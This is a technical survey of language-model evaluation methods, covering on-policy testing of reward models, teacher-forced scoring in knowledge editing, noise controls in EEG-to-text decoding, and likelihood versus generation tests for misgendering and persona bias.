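
For a reward model, the term "on-policy" can answer three different questions.

| Question | Answer that counts as on-policy |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the test responses? | The policy that the reward model will score |
| Who wrote the responses in its training data? | The policy that the reward model will score |
| What does it have in common with the policy? | A related starting model and similar training prompts |

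A reward model can be built from one language model and then trained and tested on responses by others. For example, developers can build a reward model from Llama, train it on responses by Qwen, and test it on responses by twenty other models.

### Who wrote the test responses

Two studies from 2024 tested whether accuracy on fixed responses predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 combinations, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when they optimised it against the imperfect copy:

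(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here J is the average score under the true standard, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the copy, and π* is the policy optimised against the true standard. The shortfall is called policy regret.

The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench's responses and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues then replaced the responses with ones from a single model to see whether the policy's own responses would make a better test.

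| Writer of the test responses | Correlation for best-of-n | Correlation for PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's mix of writers | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B, the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The starting policy's responses gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-n. Their advantage over the original mix for PPO was 0.04, no larger than the reported uncertainty. Wen and colleagues conclude that the test responses may not need to come from the model that developers will optimise. However, they tested only responses from before training, which may differ from those the policy writes later.

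Adding more responses per prompt raised the correlation slightly. With two responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five, the best measure reached 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO. But when the researchers held the number of pairwise judgments constant, extra responses brought no significant advantage for PPO.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), used people's votes as the standard for judging reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each chose a preferred and a rejected response to every prompt. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from such pairs without running a reward model during training.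 Finally, they collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models through Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models.

A reward model's accuracy on an earlier set of human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking of the trained models. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with that ranking. Four of the nine trained models ranked slightly below the untrained Llama, though the differences were within the margin of error.

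With only nine reward models, a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The DPO training used only responses that Llama had written before training, so the reward models never scored responses from the changed policy. Overoptimisation therefore had less opportunity to develop than it would under PPO.

### Errors among the best responses

Even a test on the policy's own responses can fail to predict the result of training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward model's mistakes among the highest-scoring responses harm training the most.

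Let u be a response's position in the reward model's ranking of the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let the score equal u. Let q(u) be the same response's true position. The chance that a response from the optimised policy is better than a random response from the starting policy is

win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du.

The factor e^(u/β) gives more weight to responses that the reward model ranks highly. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of the ranking receives 63% of the weight and the bottom half receives 0.7%. The consequences for a benchmark are clear from three hypothetical reward models:

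| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 100% | 0.900 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 75% | 0.898 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 75% | 0.595 |

The two faulty reward models make a mistake only when both responses come from the reversed half, which happens for a quarter of random pairs. They therefore have the same accuracy, although one is almost harmless and the other removes most of the benefit of training. Using on-policy test responses doesn't help, because the test pairs already come from the starting policy. The test would need to concentrate on the responses that training will make common.

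This could explain why Wen and colleagues gained little from using the policy's own responses. They also found that the most predictive tests for PPO compared a high-ranking preferred response with a middle-ranking rejected one, as the formula would suggest. The formula assumes that training reaches the best possible policy for the given β, but real training may not.

### A common origin with the policy

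Malik and colleagues use "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe how a reward model relates to the policy. They call a reward model on-policy if it started from a model in the policy's lineage, and they consider it well matched only if its training prompts also resemble those used in PPO. The terms don't describe who wrote the test responses, which are the same for every reward model.

The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A reward model counts as having the same lineage if it was built from this model or from a later stage of Tulu 3. One built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does not, even though Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained Llama model.

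The researchers trained the policy with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. They also used each reward model to select among 16 responses from the untrained policy and averaged the results on seven tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong, same lineage and similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
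| Three weak, same lineage and similar prompts | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6, 72.1, 69.5 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, different prompts | 67.1, 65.8 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. All nine strong reward models raised it to about 60, regardless of their benchmark scores. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, while the one that scored 68.5 led to 59.8. Across the nine models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

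The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. The researchers had trained some on reversed preferences, and the lowest-scoring one made the policy 16 points worse. Benchmark scores and PPO results correlate at 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but at 0.21 when that model is excluded.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the strongest best-of-16 results, yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. They were good at choosing among responses the Tulu model gave before PPO training, so poor judgment of those responses can't explain the small gains. The reward models may have become less reliable as the policy changed.

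Another possible explanation is that best-of-n and accuracy depend only on the order of the scores, whereas PPO also uses their size. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's responses affects training. A reward model could therefore rank responses well and still give a poor training signal.

The drop for the two reward models with different prompts could come from the change in prompts or from the absence of the Tulu policy's own responses in their training data. These two models were trained only on Skywork's preference data, while the strong models' training data included the Tulu preference data, which contains responses written by that policy.

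For best-of-16, the benchmark was a much better guide. Across 113 reward models, its average score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on the seven tasks. However, the researchers chose a fairly weak policy for this test. Stronger policies answered more of the questions correctly in most of their 16 attempts, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

Each PPO result comes from the best checkpoint across runs with several settings, so it would not show whether a policy improved and then declined through overoptimisation. The nine strong reward models might therefore differ more in how long a developer could safely train with them than in the best result they can produce.

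On 977 prompts, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model or its lineage slightly higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with responses from only one model could therefore favour reward models built from it. This is one reason RewardBench 2 includes responses from so many models.

### Who wrote the training responses

Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on the policy's own responses with ones trained on responses from a stronger model. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the prompts were medical questions. For each prompt, either the policy or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two responses, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of choices, used it to train the policy, and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also scored the policy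 on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by experts.

| Writer of the reward model's training responses | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

The reward model trained on Gemini's responses produced the worst policy on both measures, even though those responses were better. The reward model had learned to compare two strong answers but had to score a base model's much weaker ones.

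Adding Gemini's responses to the policy's own raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added responses taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to GPT-4.1, which both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. The combined set was also twice as large as either of the others, so having more data may explain part of the gain in win rate.

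All three reward models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so they were off-policy for a Qwen policy in the sense used by Malik and colleagues. Training with them still raised the win rate above the untrained policy's 10.8%. A reward model from another lineage can therefore be useful, at least when the policy has a lot of room to improve.

Responses from stronger models were more useful for writing grading criteria than for training a reward model directly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare strong responses and write a list of criteria for each prompt. A policy trained on the best version of these criteria had a win rate of 34.4% and a HealthBench score of 0.3513. They argue that this works because explicit criteria restrict the score to relevant features, so it depends less on the style of whoever wrote the examples.

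In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare several responses and used the judgments as rewards. They too found that judges trained on the policy's own responses led to better policies than judges trained on other responses. The judges trained on the policy's own responses also did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training.

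### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that, of two kinds of judge, the one more accurate on a fixed test usually trained the worse policy. Both kinds compared two stories and wrote a verdict, but "thinking" judges reasoned first, while "answer-only" judges gave just the letter of the better story. The test used 1,000 pairs of stories that people had posted on Reddit. A larger reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, labeled the pairs.

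Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then used the judges in online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of stories from the current policy and trains it towards the one the judge prefers. In seven of eight matched comparisons, however, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, or about a 67% win rate on the usual Elo scale. The 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero in five of the eight.

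The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing two versions of one thinking judge avoids this problem. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

These results depend on the reference judge, which is itself an answer-only model and might favour policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, so its high rating didn't mean that its stories were varied. The policies may also have learned to exploit weaknesses in the reference judge.

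The choice of test items can also make accuracy misleading. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three verifiers, which decide whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one. They measured each verifier's agreement with human labels on 168 fixed answers, then used each verifier as the reward to train Qwen3-4B-Base. They scored the trained models by their average over several mathematics and science benchmarks, on which the model averaged 13.3 before this training.

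| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify, based on rules | 6% | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a small fine-tuned model | 83% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.8 |

The fine-tuned verifier made the model worse, while the rule-based one improved it a little despite being right on only 6% of the test answers. It scored so low because the researchers had included only answers on which it disagreed with o3, a strong OpenAI model that was usually right. The 6% therefore doesn't measure how accurate the rule-based verifier was on the answers it scored during training.

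### Tests that follow the policy

To test a reward model on-policy throughout training, a developer would sample pairs of responses from the policy at several points and label the better one in each pair. Raychev and colleagues sampled stories from the policy every ten steps, but used them to rate the policy, not to measure the judge's accuracy. Their stored data did not identify individual responses well enough to work out how often the judge and the reference agreed.

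Other recent work still tests reward models on fixed responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own responses during training but evaluates it on six fixed benchmarks. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, HelpSteer3 was the dataset with the largest average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, but its prompts were difficult for the reward model to score consistently when the policy wrote the responses.

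Fixed tests need far fewer labels than tests on the policy's own responses. A fixed set of 1,000 pairs needs 1,000 labels, however many reward models it tests. Sampling 1,000 pairs from the policy at ten points in training needs 10,000 labels for each reward model, because policies trained with different reward models write different responses. The reward models would also be tested on different pairs.

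An approximation that needs less compute is to draw many responses to each prompt from one model before training. Frick and colleagues drew 32 per prompt, or 81,760 responses across four models, and measured how the quality of the reward model's top choice changed as the number of candidates grew. This can expose a flaw that the reward model scores too highly but that would usually not appear in a pair of responses. But a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear only about eight times in the whole set, and PPO could still make it common.

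## Knowledge editing scored with the correct answer supplied

Supplied text can also give away the answer that a test should check. This has happened in research on model editing, which tries to correct a fact in a language model by changing a small share of its weights instead of retraining it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give the example of the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the target answer "Horacio Coppola". After the edit, researchers test three properties:

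- reliability, which means that the model gives the new answer to the same question;
- generality, which means that it also gives the new answer to a reworded question, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?";
- locality, also called specificity, which means that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

### How the answer enters the test

Editing researchers have usually measured these properties with teacher forcing. For a target answer of five tokens, the test works as follows:

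1. Append the whole correct answer to the question and run the model over both.
2. Compare the model's most probable first token with the first token of the answer.
3. Compare its prediction for the second token, which it makes after reading the correct first token, whatever it predicted there.
4. Continue in the same way to the fifth token, then stop.
5. Report the share of the five predictions that match.

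The test supplies the correct length as well as the correct tokens, because it doesn't measure what the model would have written after the fifth token.

Suppose each token of a five-token answer is predicted correctly 90% of the time, so the token score is 90%. If errors are independent, 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of answers are fully correct. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of the answers, 90% are fully correct. If no answer contains more than one error, 50% are fully correct.

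With greedy decoding, teacher forcing can't change whether every token in the answer is right. Up to its first mistake, the model has the same text as input with or without teacher forcing, so it makes that mistake in the same place. Teacher forcing changes only the later predictions, and it raises the score when researchers give partial credit for them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the answer "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A model that would have named another university gets the first word wrong, but once it is given "Massachusetts", it can complete the name even if it couldn't have produced the answer on its own. If each word is one token and the last three are right, the model scores 75%.

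### Customary and realistic evaluation

Yang and colleagues compared the usual test with one that resembles ordinary question answering, using six editing methods. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes. ROME and MEMIT find the layers that seem to store a fact and change the weights there. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and put the new fact in an added memory.

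The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND was not used on Llama-3-8b because it doesn't support that model. Two of the datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, were standard in editing research. The researchers built the third, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in general question-answering datasets, and used only those that the unedited model got wrong. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model.

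| Element | Customary test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | The question after a short instruction |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | At a full stop, line break or end marker |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | Right or wrong, according to a judge model |

Averaged over methods and models, reliability fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. (The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the QAEdit average for Llama-2-7b-chat.) Scores also fell sharply on the two older datasets, so QAEdit's new questions explain little of the gap.

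GRACE's scores fell the most, from at least 98% with every model and dataset in the usual test to under 4% in the realistic one. WISE scored 81% to 100% in the usual test and 2% to 52% in the realistic one. ROME did much better in the realistic test, scoring 56% to 88%.

### How much of the gap teacher forcing explains

Yang and colleagues then varied one element at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions from QAEdit. The table orders their results from the usual test to the realistic one, with each row adding one more change. The last column is the average of the five methods.

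| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| With an instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| With free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| With a judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| With natural stopping | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

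When the changes are made in this order, replacing teacher forcing with free generation accounts for 19 of the 63 points lost, or about 31%. GRACE lost 38 points at this step, WISE 25 and ROME 8. Letting the model decide when to stop lowered scores by another 20 points on average. Supplying the tokens and length of the correct answer therefore accounts for well over half the gap.

The share depends on the order of the changes, however. Without the instruction, replacing teacher forcing lowers the average by only 4 points, or 6% of the gap. The test question is then identical to the edited one, so the models seldom make a first mistake for the supplied tokens to correct. WISE, which made more mistakes, still lost 14 points. In this order, natural stopping accounts for nearly all of the gap, lowering the average from 91% to 30%. Adding the instruction afterwards raises it to 34%.

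Some of the loss from natural stopping comes from what the model writes after a correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which would still give a user the right name. Other answers became wrong as they continued. One correctly gave April 1st and then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

The two tests agree more closely about some failures. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model one after another, ROME scored at most 11% even with teacher forcing, and about 0.1% in the realistic test. A developer would reject ROME for this use on either result. But WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat scored 80% with teacher forcing and 20% in the realistic test. Averaged over all methods and models, reliability in the realistic test was about 9%.

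### Locality scores for facts the model doesn't know

Supplying the answers can also hide damage to unrelated knowledge. Liu and colleagues first tested an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 2,000 questions from ZsRE's locality set. A judge model rated its freely written replies as agreeing with the dataset's answers for only 33% of the questions.

| Model's own reply | Exact answer generated | Tokens correct with teacher forcing |
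|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the dataset | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| Disagrees with the dataset | 0.0% | 37.6% |

The teacher-forced score is nearly the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The edit may therefore account for little of GRACE's 41% in the earlier test, which fell to 4% with free generation. Requiring an exact match is too strict. It rejects almost every reply that the judge accepted, because a model may answer in a full sentence or write "MIT" instead of the full name.

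Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and gradually weakened the setting that protects other knowledge. The share of unrelated ZsRE questions on which the model's most probable next token stayed the same fell from 83% to 29%. Teacher-forced accuracy was 38.5% before editing and between 39% and 43% afterwards, so it did not reflect this change.

The change in the next token may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Edits with short target answers could teach a model to skip its usual opening words, which would change the first token even if the model still knew the fact. Exact matches rose from 0.2% to about 5%, which is consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's next-token predictions before and after editing. This avoids supplying an answer, but it doesn't test the answer the model would write.

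### Whether later studies use free generation

Several later studies score answers that the model generates freely. *EtCon* (2025) asks the model to reason step by step, then judges the complete generated answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses free generation, with a limit of 50 tokens for instruction-tuned models and 1,024 for reasoning models.

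In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used the realistic test for their main results and put teacher-forced results in an appendix. They made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows reliability for their method, also called CrispEdit, and four others.

| Editing method | Teacher forcing | Free generation with an instruction | Free generation from the question alone |
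|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 99.1% | 80.5% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.1% | 46.8% | 9.9% |
| Adam-NSCL | 98.8% | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| LoRA | 93.4% | 9.1% | 18.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7% | 70.1% | 48.1% |

AlphaEdit scores lowest with teacher forcing and second highest with free generation, so a developer who relied on teacher forcing, the customary test, would have chosen badly among the existing methods. The free-generation test also uses a judge and lets the output end naturally, so teacher forcing isn't the only cause of the change in rank.

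According to Ikram and colleagues, the more aggressive methods scored low because they damaged the model's general abilities. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K fell from 73.5% to 50%, and the model answered a question about a bird's conservation status by repeating "endangered species" many times. But such damage can't explain the result for LoRA, which still scored 71% on GSM8K.

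Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, describe teacher forcing as widely adopted and cite the papers that introduced three recent editors, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They tested all three after 1,000 ZsRE edits. They also asked the model to choose between its original answer and the new one in a multiple-choice question.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact answer generated | New answer chosen |
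|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

An unedited baseline is necessary because a model with no edits already scores 46% with teacher forcing (first row). Free generation doesn't settle whether an edit worked either. RLEdit's model usually writes the new answer but chooses it less than half the time in a multiple-choice question (last column). Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits change what the model writes without replacing what it has stored. But the multiple-choice question has a different format from the one used for editing, so the result could instead mean that the edit generalises poorly.

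### Text decoded from brain recordings

The same kind of leakage misled researchers decoding text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A typical system has an encoder that processes recordings of a person reading a sentence and a pretrained language model that turns the encoder's output into words. Researchers had previously tested such systems with teacher forcing, so the language model received the correct preceding words as well as the brain signal.

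In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained systems on either EEG recordings or random numbers, then tested each system on both, with and without teacher forcing. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which measure how many of the output words also occur in the correct sentence, for two of the three language models they used.

| Language model and test | EEG in training and testing | Noise in training and testing |
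|---|---|---|
| BART, teacher forcing | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| BART, free generation | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| T5, teacher forcing | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5, free generation | 16.6 | 15.5 |

The supplied words are enough to produce the higher scores. A system that ignores the signal still predicts each word from the correct words before it, as any language model can. One test sentence says that a film is not particularly good, "but neither is it" a monstrous one. After "neither", the words "is it" are easy to guess without brain data. BART's teacher-forced output for this sentence was the same for EEG and for noise, and included "good", "but" and "is it". When BART had to write the sentence itself, it invented a biography beginning with "He was" in both cases.

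Replacing the signal with noise reveals the problem because it removes the information from the brain but keeps the supplied words. Any drop in the score would measure what the signal adds to those words, and the score did not drop. Free generation lowered the scores, but a BLEU-1 score of 14 could have been mistaken for weak decoding if noise had not scored the same.

EEG may contain information about language even if a system fails to use it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise control with eight models on the same reading data and again found no reliable difference. They then recorded two people silently recalling the same sentences up to 16 times over several days. The models used the EEG to produce a numerical representation of each sentence instead of text, and the researchers measured its correlation with a representation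 of the correct text. The models saw no part of the correct sentence during this test.

The correlations were 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise, which suggests a weak signal. But the noise scores for all eight models are identical to two decimal places on the old and new recordings, so the researchers may have reused the old baseline instead of repeating the control. Training on additional sentences that were not in the test set also brought no improvement, so the models may have learned to recognise familiar sentences rather than decode new ones.

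## Measuring misgendering by likelihood and by generated text

Misgendering means referring to a person with gendered words that don't match their gender identity, such as "she" for someone whose pronouns are "he/him". Researchers test language models for it in two ways. In a likelihood test, they supply a sentence with a gap, fill the gap with each candidate pronoun, and check which version the model gives the highest probability. In a generation test, they supply some text about the person, let the model continue it, and look at the pronouns it writes. The likelihood test treats every candidate alike, so it doesn't give the answer away as the teacher-forced tests of knowledge editing do, but the researchers still supply the rest of the sentence.

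### Running both tests on the same items

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, converted three datasets so that they could run both tests on each. Two of them, MISGENDERED and RUFF, were designed for likelihood tests. A MISGENDERED item states a named person's pronouns and then leaves a gap, as in "[gap] rarely showed any emotion". A RUFF item instead shows the pronoun in use, for example by mentioning that an accountant's stomach was full after "her" meal. The third, TANGO, supplies only an opening for the model to continue. The pronouns were "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a neopronoun (a newer alternative to the other three).

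The researchers turned a gap sentence into a generation test by either ending the text just before the gap or filling the gap with the correct pronoun, then having the model continue. They turned TANGO into a likelihood test by shortening the model's own continuation until it contained only one pronoun, then rewriting it with each of the four pronouns.

They tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families, generating five 50-token continuations per item. A program checked the first pronoun in each continuation. The continuation passed if that pronoun was correct or if it contained no pronoun.

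### How often the tests disagreed

The two tests gave different results for 20.2% of items, and for 24.2% of those with "xe". Chance alone could produce 80% agreement. If each test passes 89% of items and the results are unrelated, the tests still disagree on only about 20%. The researchers therefore calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated results. The table gives its range across models and pronouns, using text cut before the gap for the first two datasets.

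| Dataset | Designed for | Items per pronoun | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | Likelihood | 750 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| RUFF | Likelihood | 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| TANGO | Generation | 480 | 0.40 to 0.76 |

Some of the correlations are low because a model rarely fails one of the tests. The larger Mixtral model passed every "xe" item in MISGENDERED's likelihood test, so its results on those items did not vary and could not correlate with any others.

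Subramonian and colleagues suggest that agreement was better on TANGO because the models generated its sentences, whereas they would be unlikely to generate those in the other two datasets. But the conversion also makes agreement more likely, because the model wrote the words after the pronoun to follow the one it had generated, so they probably fit that pronoun best. The researchers also had to discard continuations without a pronoun, which the generation test counts as passes.

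On MISGENDERED, models from the same family had similar patterns of disagreement regardless of size, except with "xe". On TANGO, the patterns did not group by family.

### Disagreement caused by sampling

In an appendix, Subramonian and colleagues derive how often the tests must disagree. Let b be the text before the gap and a the text after it. The likelihood test picks the pronoun p* with the highest value of

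Pr(p | b) × Pr(a | b, p).

Now suppose the model continues freely from b and begins with a pronoun of the same grammatical case. The chance that it writes a pronoun other than p* is

δ = 1 − Pr(p* | b) / Σ Pr(p | b),

where the sum covers all the candidates. This is smallest when p* is also the most likely next pronoun:

δ_min = 1 − max Pr(p | b) / Σ Pr(p | b).

For example, suppose a model gives the correct pronoun 70% of the total probability it assigns to the four pronouns, and the text after the gap doesn't change which pronoun is most likely. On 100 such items, the model would score 100% on the likelihood test but about 70% on generated text, because it would sample a wrong pronoun about 30% of the time. The likelihood score measures how often the correct pronoun is the most likely one, and the generation score measures how often a reader would see it.

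Greedy decoding would remove this difference, because the model would always write the most likely pronoun. A researcher can also get the 30% failure rate without sampling any text by reporting the probability of 0.7 instead of only which pronoun is most likely.

However, δ counts every difference in pronoun, even when the two tests give the same verdict. If a wrong pronoun has a share of 0.5, the correct one 0.3 and another wrong one 0.2, the model fails the likelihood test and δ is 0.5. The verdicts differ in 30% of completions, because the second wrong pronoun also fails the generation test.

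The derivation also treats each pronoun as a single token. Tokenizers often split neopronouns into several tokens, so in the experiments the researchers divided each sentence's score by its number of tokens. This can change which version scores better. If one version has a total surprise of 40 nats over 20 tokens and another has 41 nats over 21 tokens, the second is less probable as a whole but scores better per token (1.95 nats against 2.00).

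### Disagreement caused by writing a different sentence

The text after the gap can also change the result. Suppose the correct pronoun has a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, but the supplied ending has a probability of 0.001 after the correct pronoun and 0.003 after the wrong one. The products are 0.0007 and 0.0009, so the model fails the likelihood test. When it writes the pronoun and the ending itself, it still uses the correct pronoun 70% of the time.

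The model may also write no pronoun at that point. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) splits the negative log-probability of a correct answer into three parts: one for giving any of the listed options, one for choosing the correct option among them, and one for wording it in a particular way. A forced choice measures only the second part. If a model gives the four pronouns a combined probability of 10% and the correct one 7%, the correct pronoun's share is 0.7, but the likelihood test doesn't measure what the model writes in the other 90% of cases.

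Suppose 60% of completions refer to the person only by name, and half of the rest use the correct pronoun. Then 80% of completions pass the generation test, although only 20% contain the correct pronoun. Greedy decoding wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because the model's most likely continuation may have no pronoun either.

Subramonian and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributes, but their results suggest that sampling is not the only one. For each item, they calculated the share of the five continuations whose result differed from the likelihood test. On MISGENDERED, with the text cut before the gap, the distributions they fitted for the Llama models were concentrated near 0 and 1. If sampling were the only cause, the expected share could not exceed 0.75, because the most likely of four pronouns always has at least a quarter of their combined probability. A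 share near 1 could occur if a model fails the likelihood test but uses no pronouns in any of its continuations.

### What pronoun counting misses

Two of the researchers annotated 2,400 continuations from the converted MISGENDERED and RUFF datasets. They agreed on the pronoun label for 96% of the 200 continuations that both annotated. For many models, the program's labels matched the human labels less often. The program missed wrong pronouns that came after a correct one, and it couldn't determine what a pronoun referred to. In a passage about a dietitian, it counted "them" as misgendering although the word referred to things to be remembered.

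The annotators also distinguished correct pronouns from avoidance, both of which the program counts as passes. When the text stopped before the gap, Llama 70B often avoided pronouns for people who use "xe", while it used the other pronouns correctly. Models used the correct pronoun more often when the supplied text had already filled the gap with it.

Other gendered words can misgender someone too, but comparing four pronouns in a fixed sentence can't detect them. One model, told that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his", wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". Such words were more common in MISGENDERED, which uses names, than in RUFF, which uses occupations. Subramonian and colleagues caution that whether these words count as misgendering depends on the person and the context.

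In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) used a generation test closer to an everyday task, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote 640 texts as journalism or humour. Misgendering was below 5% when the original used "he" or "she", but the models often introduced gendered pronouns when the original used "they" or no pronoun. One rewrite changed "they" to "she" for a "Mrs. Thompson", except inside a quotation. Both models are now old, so current rates may differ. It is hard to study added gendered pronouns with a likelihood test when the text gives no pronoun, because the test needs a correct pronoun to compare with the others.

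### Stable scores for assigned personas

Likelihood can give steadier results when the output is short. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told models that they were, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, then gave them 1,800 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU. They scored Llama 3.1 8B both on the letter it wrote and on the letter with the highest likelihood. Accuracy varied less across personas when measured by likelihood (average standard deviation 0.013) than by written answers (0.020). On philosophy questions, the female persona scored 70% and the male persona 63% by written answers, but both scored 67% by likelihood.

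The researchers attribute the extra variation to noise in generation. Random sampling probably explains only part of it, because they used a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the only other answer 0.4 writes the first about 98% of the time. The rest of the variation could come from what the model writes around or instead of a letter. The researchers ran each condition only once, so separating noise from a lasting effect of the persona would require repeated runs.

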